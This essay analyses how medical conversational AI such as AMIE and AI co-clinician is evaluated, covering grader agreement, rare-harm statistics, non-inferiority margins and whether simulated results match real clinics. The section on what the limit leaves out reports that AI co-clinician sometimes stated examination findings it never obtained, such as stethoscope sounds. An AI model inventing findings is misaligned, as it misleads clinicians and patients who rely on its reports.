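Disagreement among physicians also limits a grader's agreement score, because no grader can agree with both physicians when they disagree with each other. If two physicians disagree in 22.5% of cases, a grader's average agreement with an individual physician can be at most 100% minus half of 22.5%, or about 89%. HealthBench's grader, the 2025 model GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians between 55% and 75% of the time, depending on the topic, which is about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This shows that the grader could stand in for one more physician of the same kind, but not whether the grader or the physicians were right when they disagreed.

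Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar point about a study in which a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They think the models were probably more consistent rather than better at judging, and a grader can be consistent while making the same mistake every time.

Other recent results are less favourable to automatic graders. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study of real cases in which more than 400 physicians gave substantially different ratings from AI graders. In another study, the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining graders helped only slightly. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends testing a grader separately on each criterion. A grader that recognises a polite answer might still be poor at judging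 whether a patient needs an ambulance.

The length of an answer can also mislead graders. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test built from clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length for this reason. The adjustment would matter for a system like AMIE, whose messages were much longer than the physicians' in the text studies.

### When the grader and the system share a base model

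Med-PaLM 2 checked AMIE's diagnoses, although both models came from PaLM 2. The researchers considered them different enough for one to check the other because Google had trained AMIE for conversations and Med-PaLM 2 for answering medical questions.

Using a grader built on the same base model as the system is probably safe for matching diagnoses, because the answer key supplies the correct diagnosis and the grader only has to recognise that "COPD" and "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" are the same thing. The danger is much greater when the grader needs medical knowledge of its own. If the base model learned from outdated texts that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the system may recommend the drug and the grader may mark that as correct. The grader may even mark down a physician who chose a safer drug. Further training on different material might not correct the error in either model.

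In the pilot for the video study, Gemini 3 Flash graded a version of AMIE that ran partly on the same model. A rough check on its grading is to compare the scores it gave with physicians' scores from the main study.

| AMIE's lead over physicians, both by video | Automatic grader, pilot | Physician reviewers, main study |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 10.8 points | 15 points |
| Treatment plan | −5 points | 12 points |

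The grader rated AMIE less favourably than the physicians did, and even rated the physicians' treatment plans above AMIE's. The comparison is rough because the pilot had only 20 scenarios, all different from those in the main study. Still, it gives no sign that the grader generally favoured AMIE, a related model. It would not reveal a gap in knowledge that the two models shared about one or two diseases.

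A better check is to have a model from another company grade the same consultations, and have specialists read the ones where the two graders disagree. Models from different companies may still share some mistakes because they learn from many of the same texts. The researchers say automatic grading was useful for comparing versions of AMIE but can't replace a study with physicians.

### Comparing the remedies

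An answer key is the best way to help reviewers judge diagnoses from a system that may be as good as they are. With a correct key, they could fairly score even a system that was far better at diagnosis than they were. The key is less useful when the system proposes a good plan that the key's author never considered, or makes an error that nobody expected.

Case-specific rubrics, such as the video study's 20-point checklists, divide a consultation into small decisions that are easier to judge. But the people who write rubrics can also be wrong. *MDIA* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional started with 15,079 conversations by clinicians, which its makers narrowed to 525. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects the results of treatment, compared the test's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. It excluded 150 criteria about matters such as formatting. Of the remaining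 985, the guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28 (3%). Most of the others concerned points that the guidelines did not mention.

Even a 3% error rate can matter in a long checklist. If each of 20 items independently had a 2.8% chance of contradicting a guideline, about 43% of checklists would have at least one such item. A system that followed the guidelines perfectly would lose points on those checklists. As systems become more accurate, errors in the rubric will account for a larger share of the points they lose.

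When a panel discusses its cases, a specialist who knows an obscure fact can explain it to the others, rather than being outvoted as they would be if everyone voted separately. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on work with medical records, used a panel of 11 physicians to review each task over several rounds. The physicians approved or rejected each proposed change and gave their reasons. But discussion also lets a confident member persuade the rest of something false, so panels should record everyone's opinion beforehand. Since panels are expensive, they are best saved for disputed cases. At the rate of disagreement about escalation in the first AMIE study, that would be roughly 40 of the 159 cases.

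AI can help reviewers by finding evidence. For its comparison with guidelines, *Position* used Gemini 3 Flash to look for a passage that supported each criterion, then inspected the results by hand. Checking a quoted passage is much easier than remembering every guideline. A model could similarly place each claim in a consultation next to the line in the transcript or guideline that supports it, so that unsupported claims stand out.

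Reviewers who use an AI tool that marks possible errors might rely on it and stop looking for errors it hasn't marked. They should therefore rate each consultation alone before they see the tool's findings. Evaluators can test whether the tool helps by planting errors in the consultations. If reviewers find 8 of 20 planted errors alone and 15 of 20 with the tool, it is worth using, unless they also reject many more correct answers. The tool should run on a different base model from the system under test.

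Later clinical outcomes depend least on what reviewers know. If a scan finds a clot in the lung two days after the consultation, that confirms the diagnosis even if three reviewers thought it far-fetched. The supplement to the first AMIE study suggests that future studies measure health outcomes, complaints, costs and satisfaction among real patients. Actors have no health outcomes to measure, so this remedy is available only once a system is used with patients, when a later review of their records can also settle many diagnoses. Outcomes can mislead too, because most people with chest pain will be fine even after bad advice, so a study needs a great many patients to detect harm to the few.

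## Working out what a few hundred consultations show about harm

A system can have a higher average score than physicians and still be more dangerous. Suppose physicians get 4.2 out of 5 in each of 159 consultations. A system gets 4.8 in 155 of them and 1 in the other four, where it tells patients who need an ambulance to stay at home. Its average is 4.7, but a clinic would be right to refuse it.

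A milder version of this appeared in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI co-clinician, a Google DeepMind system that talks to patients by live video. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios, then rated the system and three primary care physicians on general scales and on a checklist for each case.

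| | AI co-clinician | PCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis (general scale) | 73% | 84% |
| Management plan (general scale) | 82% | 90% |
| Triage, or how urgently to send the patient for care (checklist) | 92% | 92% |
| Treatment steps (checklist) | 69% | 88% |
| Red flags, or warning signs of dangerous illness (checklist) | 67% | 87% |

The system came fairly close to the physicians on the general scales but was 20 points behind on red flags. In the depression case, it did not properly screen for self-harm. The researchers also noticed that it stayed fluent when it left out important questions, while the physicians became less fluent with conditions they were less sure about. A reviewer who relies on hesitation as a sign of trouble would miss the system's omissions.

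These gaps are imprecise because each side had only 30 consultations and the residents knew when they were talking to a physician. But they show why a study needs to count dangerous errors separately and report how many it could have missed.

### When nothing goes wrong

If a study finds no grave errors, the best single estimate of their rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. In their 1983 *JAMA* article "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained how much higher it could be.

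Suppose every consultation has the same chance *p* of a grave error. The chance that *n* independent consultations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for *n* above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

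| Consultations without a grave error | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 98 (patients analysed in the Boston clinic study) | 3.1% |
| 159 (first AMIE study) | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A service that made grave errors in 1.9% of its consultations would make about two a day if it held 100 consultations a day. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 consultations with the system, roughly 19 times as many as AMIE had in its first study. If three reviewers assessed each consultation, the system's consultations alone would require about 9,000 reviews.

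A few hundred consultations are enough to find common errors. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on rating harm automatically, cites a study in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. At a rate of 5%, 159 consultations would contain about eight unsafe ones on average, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 3,000.

The upper limit rises quickly with each grave error. It is about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two, which for 159 consultations is 3.0% and 4.0%.

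*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the usual approximate formulas for a confidence interval don't work when there are no events, and that researchers often don't report an interval at all. When they do, readers need to know whether it is one-sided or two-sided. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) explains that the rule of three gives a one-sided limit. With no events, the two-sided 95% interval that most medical papers use has an upper limit of about 3.7/*n*, or 2.3% for 159 consultations.

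Tuyl and colleagues also warn against using 3 as an upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate were 1.9%, the next 159 consultations would contain three grave errors on average, but there would be about a 35% chance of four or more.

### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to patients like the ones in the study, and the first AMIE study had very few with any particular emergency. Four of its main cases were pulmonary embolisms. Even if AMIE handled all four safely, the upper limit on its error rate for that disease would be 53%. (With so few cases, the exact formula is needed.)

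The limit also covers only errors that reviewers would notice. If reviewers catch 60% of grave errors, 159 consultations without a reported error provide about as much evidence as 95 with perfect reviewers, and the upper limit rises from 1.9% to 3.1%. Reviewers are less likely to suspect a false finding if it fits the diagnosis. Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings it had never obtained, such as sounds heard through a stethoscope, apparently because they fitted the expected course of the case.

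Finally, the upper limit applies only to the version of the system that was tested. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies were taking too long. The researchers expected only a minimal loss of quality. But if the two versions make different errors, each has been tested on only about 50 patients, which gives an upper limit of about 6% for each.

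### Why the physicians' 159 consultations count as fewer

The rule of three assumes that the consultations are independent. The physicians' consultations in the first AMIE study were not independent, because 20 physicians did about eight each. A physician who forgets to ask one patient about medication will probably forget with others, so eight consultations by one physician provide less information about physicians in general than eight by different physicians.

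The formula for repeated diagnoses also applies here. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same physician, the effective number is 159 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 94. The table shows how much the results depend on that assumption.

| Assumed correlation within a physician | Effective number of consultations | Upper limit if no grave errors occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 1.9% |
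| 0.05 | 118 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 94 | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 51 | 5.8% |

For rare errors, the choice of physicians can matter even more. Suppose 5% of physicians have a dangerous habit, such as never sending patients with chest pain to hospital once the pain has stopped. A study with 20 physicians would include none with this habit 36% of the time, and physicians would look safer than they are. The other 64% of the time, it would include at least one, and physicians could look much worse.

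In the study by Shah and colleagues, only three physicians conducted the 30 human consultations. The analysis adjusts for the scenario and the actor, since some cases are harder and some actors are more generous, but it does not account for the possibility that three other physicians would have done better or worse.

This correction doesn't apply to AMIE's consultations, because they all came from the one system the study set out to measure, but they can still cluster by disease and by actor. Once a system is in use, a gap in its knowledge also affects every similar patient in every clinic that uses it, whereas a physician's bad habit affects only that physician's patients.

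### Generalisability theory

Medical schools have a related problem. They want to know whether a student who did well at ten stations would do well at ten others, and they study this with generalisability theory, which divides the variation in scores according to its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which applies the theory to human and AI markers, sets out seven sources:

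- persons, because some candidates are better than others
- tasks, because some are harder
- raters, because some are stricter
- persons and tasks together, because a candidate may be good at some tasks and poor at others
- persons and raters together, because a rater may favour certain candidates
- tasks and raters together, because a rater may be strict only on certain tasks
- all three together, along with whatever variation is left over

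In a simple examination where everyone faces the same stations, the main result is the generalisability coefficient:

coefficient = person variance ÷ (person variance + error variance ÷ number of stations)

A coefficient of 1 means other stations would rank the candidates in the same order, and 0 means the ranking is pure chance. Suppose 15% of the variation at a single station comes from real differences between candidates and 85% is error.

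| Stations | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.80 |
| 159 | 0.97 |

Real examinations often fall in the middle of this range. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 estimates from 39 studies and found an average reliability across stations of 0.66, on a similar scale. A later review by Peng, Luo and colleagues, *Impact of station number and duration time per station on the reliability*, found values from 0.43 to 0.93. Schools usually want at least 0.8 for important examinations. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* reports that one examination for surgeons needed 38 stations and three hours to reach that level.

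The main difficulty is that doing well with one patient is a poor guide to doing well with the next. In *When less is more*, a study of a teamwork rating scale, about 18% of the variation in individual students' scores with two stations came from students doing better at one station than the other. Using eight stations would reduce that share to about 6% and raise the reliability coefficient to 0.90.

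The 159 cases in the first AMIE study are plenty for measuring AMIE's average quality on similar cases, but about eight consultations per physician are too few to tell which physicians were good. If the researchers published individual scores, readers could see how much physicians varied overall but could not reliably identify the best one.

Brannick and colleagues also found that ratings of interpersonal skills were less consistent across stations than ratings of clinical skills, but more consistent within a station. An examiner who likes a candidate's manner probably gives high marks on all the related items, but the candidate may come across differently with another patient or examiner. This is another reason not to treat AMIE's many advantages in communication as separate findings.

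Shah and colleagues could check this directly because two different actors played ten of their scenarios. They compared how each actor ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.71 for red flags, 0.14 for explaining things clearly and −0.06 for dealing with the patient's concerns. The more specific items gave more repeatable results, which is encouraging because they include most of the safety items.

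A high coefficient still provides little information about rare harm, because a system that is excellent with 99.5% of patients and dangerous with the rest would have a very stable average.

### Escalation and confabulation in the first AMIE study

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* calls AMIE "non-inferior" to the physicians on escalation and confabulation, but its methods do not state a margin, meaning how much worse AMIE could perform and still count as non-inferior.

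A system passes a non-inferiority test only if the worst end of the confidence interval for the difference is better than the margin. If the margin is 5 percentage points and the interval runs from 3 points worse to 6 points better, the system passes. If the interval runs from 7 points worse to 7 points better, it fails, even though the measured difference is zero.

The second interval is realistic. In the August 2026 video study, reviewers found no confabulation in 93 of AMIE's 100 video consultations and in 93 of the physicians'. If the seven failures on each side were in different scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 7 percentage points either side of zero, so AMIE's true rate of confabulation could be well above or well below the physicians'.

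The number of cases needed depends heavily on the margin. When both sides see the same patients, a rough formula is:

cases needed = share of cases where only one side fails × (2.8 ÷ margin)²

The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of passing if the two sides are truly equal. The table uses the 14% share from the example above.

| Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 |
| 5 points | 440 |
| 2 points | 2,700 |
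| 1 point | 11,000 |

So 159 cases could support a margin of 10 points but not 5. For escalation, a 10-point margin would mean accepting wrong advice for up to 100 more patients in every 1,000, which no clinic should do if the error is a missed emergency.

Tests for a difference are especially weak when errors are rare. Suppose AMIE gave dangerous escalation advice in five of the 159 cases and the physicians gave none. An exact test would give a P value of 0.06, so the researchers would report no significant difference, even though AMIE had given dangerous advice in 3% of cases.

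Other studies have the same problem. Shah and colleagues describe AI co-clinician as "statistically non-inferior" in communication and counselling, but their methods don't mention a non-inferiority margin either. AI co-clinician scored 75% and the physicians scored 92%. A 17-point gap in a small study is a reason to run a larger one, even if the gap isn't statistically significant.

The Boston researchers wrote more cautiously that they found no significant difference in the safety of the management plans (P = 1.0). They had multiplied each P value by five to correct for testing five questions. Since a P value can't exceed 1, any original value of 0.2 or more would be reported as 1.0, so this result doesn't show that the plans were equally safe.

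On the two AMIE axes, the study found no sign of a large difference between AMIE and the physicians, but AMIE could still be somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous. The confabulation axis also does not account for severity, since getting the date of an operation wrong counts the same as inventing a normal heart tracing.

### Rating how bad each error is

A team at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions built the NOHARM benchmark to measure the severity of harm (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). The team started from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists about real patients, changed details to protect the patients' privacy, and kept 100 cases in ten specialties.

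For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 1 means taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means omitting it could. Ratings near the middle mean the action is optional or uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise, it was downgraded to moderate.

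The study covered 20 recent language models and four AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%, so even the worst system was better than no advice. That comparison is useful where patients have no access to a specialist, but most clinics need to compare a system with their own doctors.

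More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral. The confabulation axis in AMIE-style studies covers false statements, so a consultation can score well on it even if it leaves out a vital question or test.

Wu and colleagues note that NOHARM's percentages are not rates of harm to patients. Their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up. The systems also received a written case instead of interviewing a patient, so the results leave out harm from questions that a conversational agent fails to ask.

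The severity ratings could still be used in a study with actors. For its overall score, NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Here are invented results for 159 consultations on each side:

| | Physicians | System |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 30 | 8 |
| Moderate errors | 4 | 2 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 3 |
| All errors | 35 | 13 |
| Weighted total (1, 8, 24) | 86 | 96 |

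The system makes far fewer errors but has the worse weighted total. If a severe error counted 10 instead of 24, the system would have the better total, 54 against 72. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because the ranking of models was stable around those values, which doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Researchers should therefore publish the counts at each level and describe every severe error, so that a clinic can apply its own judgement.

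### Harms that actors can't suffer

Severity ratings are predictions of the harm an error might cause. Some harms result from events after the conversation, and a study with actors ends before those events can happen.

**Patients may misunderstand good advice or ignore it.** Even doctors do this. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases, some with help from the language model GPT-5.4. Those who had help often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested. If they had included all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own answers. A patient who is ill and has no medical training will probably miss or ignore more of the good advice.

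**A conversation may delay care.** Someone with a weak arm and slurred speech may spend 20 minutes typing answers before the system tells them to call an ambulance. The advice is correct, but stroke treatment should start as soon as possible. False reassurance can cause longer delays if a patient's symptoms return and the patient thinks the system has already dealt with them. Researchers can at least record how many minutes passed before the system gave urgent advice.

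**Needless tests can hurt people.** One referee warned in the *Peer Review File* that a system that assumes illness could lead to more of them. If a system recommended a needless invasive test in 5% of consultations, and one such test in 200 caused a serious complication, one patient would be injured in every 4,000 consultations. A study of 159 consultations would contain about eight needless recommendations, and probably nobody would call any of them dangerous. NOHARM would also miss part of this harm, since its raters did not consider costs or the burden on the health system.

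**Patients can get worse after the chat.** A system may reasonably tell a patient with mild stomach pain to wait, and the patient may then develop clear signs of appendicitis overnight. The patient's safety then depends on whether the system explained what to watch for and how soon to act. An actor's condition changes only if the change is scripted. A second conversation, set 12 hours later with new symptoms, would test whether the system recognises that its earlier advice no longer applies.

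### Looking for danger on purpose

Researchers can learn more about rare errors by choosing cases where those errors are likely. Suppose a system handles 300 different emergencies without missing one. By the rule of three, it misses at most 1% of such emergencies. If 2% of a clinic's patients have one, missed emergencies would affect at most 0.02% of all patients, or 1 in 5,000. Showing this with ordinary patients would take 15,000 consultations. This method works only if the 300 cases resemble the emergencies that the clinic sees, and it doesn't measure harm to the other 98% of patients.

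*Assessing the validity of an OSCE* describes an examination built in this way, with five stations on rare, urgent or complex hormone disorders. One was thyroid storm, a life-threatening surge of thyroid hormone. The difference between trainees in the specialty and trainees in general internal medicine accounted for 59% of the variation in scores. Only ten trainees took part, but the result suggests that a few hard cases can separate people who know a dangerous disease well from those who don't.

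The cases should include difficult patients as well as difficult diseases. A man with depression might say only that he is tired, and mention suicidal thoughts only if asked directly. A woman with chest pain might insist that it is indigestion and refuse to go to hospital because of the cost. Each difficult patient should be compared with a cooperative patient who has the same illness, just as vague cases are compared with textbook ones.

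For each of the 100 NOHARM cases, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the changed versions. A system that passes a case may therefore fail with a similar patient who also has an irrelevant old illness.

Language models can also give different answers to identical messages, so researchers should run the most dangerous cases many times, which simulated patients make practical. If a system misses a heart attack in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of not showing the error. Twenty runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once.

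Repeating a case or changing it slightly adds less information than testing a new one. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks including variants, but results on versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the clustering formula, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues account for this by treating each original case and its variants as one unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

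Thousands of conversations are too many for physicians to read. *No-Harm-Jury* instead uses a panel of language models, which gave 2,849 answers a total of 99,715 scores, or 35 per answer. But it cites a study in which different language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). More scores don't help if the models are measuring different things or all miss the same error.

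A practical compromise is to have physicians read every conversation that an automatic grader flags, plus a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 unflagged conversations and find no severe errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the severe error rate among unflagged conversations, with 95% confidence. A set of 6,000 unflagged conversations could still contain up to about 60 severe errors.

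## Checking simulated results against real patients

A system can handle thousands of well-chosen simulated cases safely and still do badly in a clinic. To find out whether simulated results predict clinical ones, researchers have to compare the two. They have done this with human doctors for decades, with mixed results. For AMIE, the best evidence so far comes from one study of 98 patients in Boston.

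### What tests predict about doctors

In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) tested 36 Dutch family doctors with actors playing patients who had one of four complaints: headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes. The doctors saw all four complaints in an examination they knew about, and again when actors came to their surgeries posing as ordinary patients.

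The doctors did more of what they were supposed to do when they were examined than when they were at work. Their overall scores in the two settings were almost unrelated, so the doctors who did best in the examination were not generally the best in their own surgeries. The scores were related only when the researchers took into account how long the consultations lasted and how efficiently the doctors used the time. Rethans and colleagues concluded that what doctors can do differs from what they do in practice.

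Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000) found closer agreement in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*. They studied 20 doctors at two American outpatient clinics. Actors visited unannounced, posing as patients with common conditions such as back pain and diabetes, and reported what the doctor had done. The doctors also answered written versions of the same cases, and the researchers scored the medical records of the actors' visits.

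| Method | Share of recommended care the doctors gave |
|---|---|
| Report by an unannounced actor | 76.2% |
| Written case | 71.0% |
| Medical record | 65.6% |

Doctors' average score on the written cases was within about 5 points of their average with actors in their own clinics. But group averages can match even if individual doctors score differently on a test than in practice. Scores based on medical records were the lowest, largely because doctors don't write down everything they do.

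Neither study followed real patients. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) did so indirectly in *Physician scores on a national clinical skills examination as predictors of complaints to medical regulatory authorities*. They tracked complaints against 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's national clinical skills examination, an OSCE, between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, 17.1% of the doctors had received at least one complaint that the regulator judged worth pursuing.

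A communication score two standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between an average doctor and one near the bottom, was associated with 1.17 more of these complaints per 100 doctors per year. That is a 38% increase, which implies a rise from about 3.1 to 4.3. This is good evidence that the examination measures something that matters to patients years later. But the score is a weak guide to any one doctor, because even among low scorers more than 95 in 100 would go through a typical year without such a complaint.

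### Whether the link carries over to a machine

Some of the reasons for the gap in the Dutch study don't apply to a language model. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip questions that the same doctor would ask in front of an examiner. AMIE has no queue of patients to get through and can ask its twentieth question as easily as its first. In this respect, a simulated result might predict a language model's behaviour with real patients better than it predicts a doctor's.

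Real patients still behave differently from simulated ones. They get tired of typing, and some want to talk about something other than the complaint on the appointment list. Rethans and colleagues used actors in both settings, so even their study doesn't measure these differences.

The Canadian result is harder to apply to diagnostic agents. Among the thousands of doctors compared, those with higher scores tended to get fewer complaints. But these doctors had all been through medical school and supervised training, which gives most of them basic abilities that the examination doesn't test. For example, a doctor who can take a history from an actor can almost certainly also notice that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, while a text system with the same score can't.

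A comparable study of AI systems would need OSCE scores and clinical results for perhaps 20 systems, and developers might replace those systems before the results came in. The Canadian researchers could follow the same doctors for up to 12 years, whereas Google has moved AMIE from PaLM 2 through several generations of Gemini in about three years.

### How the Boston study worked

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* that October. From April to November 2025, AMIE interviewed patients before urgent appointments at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

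Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinic's PCPs, who included residents and nurse practitioners, received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers withheld from the patient and the PCP.

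Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists read each patient's medical record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. The researchers treated this diagnosis as correct (the reference standard). Separately, three physicians from a panel of eight rated AMIE's and the PCP's diagnoses and plans for each patient.

The study had no comparison arm. Every patient talked to AMIE and then saw a PCP, so the study can't show whether patients would have done better or worse without AMIE. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes well beyond what this design can support. The preprint's evidence for better relationships comes mainly from interviews, in which PCPs said they built rapport faster with patients who had already organised their story.

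### How AMIE did

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%). The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is roughly 46% to 66%.

The reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE and the PCPs in the quality of their diagnoses, or in whether their plans were safe and appropriate. They rated the PCPs' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

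The table compares these results with those of the studies that used actors. The simulated accuracy figures come from the guardrailed and video studies.

| | With actors | In the Boston clinic |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE's first diagnosis correct | 82% to 91% | 56% |
| Correct diagnosis in AMIE's first three | 98% (video study) | 75% |
| Diagnoses compared with physicians' | AMIE ahead | No significant difference |
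| Plans compared with physicians' | AMIE mostly ahead | Physicians ahead on cost and practicality |
| Ratings of AMIE by the person interviewed | High | Mostly favourable, but lower |

AMIE was right less often with real patients than with simulated ones, and it no longer outperformed the physicians. These two differences need separate explanations, because harder cases would lower everyone's accuracy without necessarily changing who did better.

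### Why AMIE was right less often

Guardrailed AMIE was more accurate with actors than the Boston version was with real patients, even though it ran on an older Gemini model. A newer base model would normally be expected to help, so the model's age is not a plausible explanation for the Boston version's lower accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two systems had different instructions and graders.

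The choice of cases probably accounts for much of the drop. Scenario packs are written so that a good interviewer can solve each case, and the video study left out cases that could not be solved from text alone. Nobody filters a clinic's cases this way. A patient with a sore throat may have a bacterial or a viral infection, and without a swab the history is often not enough to tell which.

Real patients also do things that a case writer might not think of. Two of the 114 people who began a chat had to leave the study because they told AMIE about problems that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the record was different from what the patient wanted to discuss. Another patient's symptoms cleared up before the appointment.

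AMIE's confidence didn't help identify its mistakes, because it rose as a conversation went on whether or not the diagnosis was right. In the cases AMIE got right, its list of possible diagnoses was usually better from the first turn, and further questions improved it. More questions didn't help in the cases it got wrong. A clinic therefore couldn't simply send the low-confidence cases to a doctor and trust AMIE's diagnosis in the rest.

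### How firm the final diagnoses were

Accuracy also depends on the reference standard. With actors, the correct diagnosis is the one in the script. In Boston, a diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 patients. The other 52 had no such test, and for most of them the final diagnosis was probably just the PCP's opinion. The researchers acknowledge that this standard is less robust, since many urgent complaints go away before anyone finds the cause.

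Errors in the reference standard can make AMIE look less accurate than it is. If the recorded diagnosis was wrong for ten of those 52 patients, a system that diagnosed every patient correctly would match the record for only 88 of the 98, or 90%.

Patients' records can make AMIE look more accurate than it is. For example, if a patient has mild pneumonia but AMIE suggests bronchitis, the PCP may read this before the appointment and agree. If the cough then clears up, the record will say bronchitis, and AMIE's wrong diagnosis will be counted as correct. The three internists who settled the final diagnoses didn't see AMIE's output, but the PCPs who wrote the records could. Of the 44 completed surveys in which a PCP had been able to read AMIE's transcript or summary, 25 indicated that it had probably or definitely changed what the PCP did.

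AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the patients without a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant. A difference like this could arise because AMIE's suggestions influenced the records or because those patients had more obvious illnesses. The result for the 46 tested patients is more trustworthy, and AMIE still did well with them, but PCPs chose whom to test and may have been following AMIE's suggestions when they did.

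The study can't fairly measure the PCPs' accuracy because the final diagnosis was often their own. In those cases they would score close to 100% whatever the patient had, so the comparison with PCPs is based on reviewers' ratings.

### Why the lead disappeared

The PCPs had an examination, the medical record and AMIE's interview, so the comparison was in effect between AMIE and PCPs who had AMIE's help.

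It is unclear how many PCPs used that help. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients, and for 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. So PCPs had seen AMIE's work for at least 44 patients, and at most 82 if they had also seen it for all 38 patients without a survey.

Extra information would explain the difference in cost and practicality especially well. A primary care physician who presses on a sore knee may rule out a fracture without an X-ray, while a system that has only the patient's description has to recommend one to be safe. The researchers make a similar argument.

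The researchers could easily use their existing records to test whether missing information explains the difference between AMIE's plans and the PCPs'. They could give AMIE the examination findings and medical history and ask it for new plans. If these were as cheap and practical as the PCPs' plans, missing information was the problem. If they still included too many tests, the problem would be AMIE's judgement. The reverse test would have other physicians write plans from the AMIE transcript alone, so that they and AMIE had the same information.

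A simpler possible explanation for the difference in cost and practicality is that the earlier studies barely measured them. The form in the first AMIE study covered whether tests and treatments were appropriate but had no separate axis for cost. AMIE might have done worse than physicians on cost with actors too, so the difference may not come from the patients, and one more question on the form could have revealed it years earlier.

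The medium probably mattered too. AMIE's lead had shrunk in the video pilot, where physicians could speak instead of type, and the Boston PCPs saw patients in person or by telehealth, as they normally do.

A small lead could also have gone unnoticed. Suppose reviewers preferred one diagnosis over the other in 30% of cases and rated the rest as equal. With 98 patients, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so a true lead of 7 points for either side would usually not be statistically significant. The researchers also shortened AMIE's lists to hide who had written them, which made a lead harder to detect.

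On the other hand, the PCPs' plans were taken from the medical record. In the study by Peabody and colleagues, records captured less of the doctors' work than the actors' reports did, by about 11 percentage points. If the Boston records were similarly incomplete, the PCPs' plans were better than they appeared to the reviewers.

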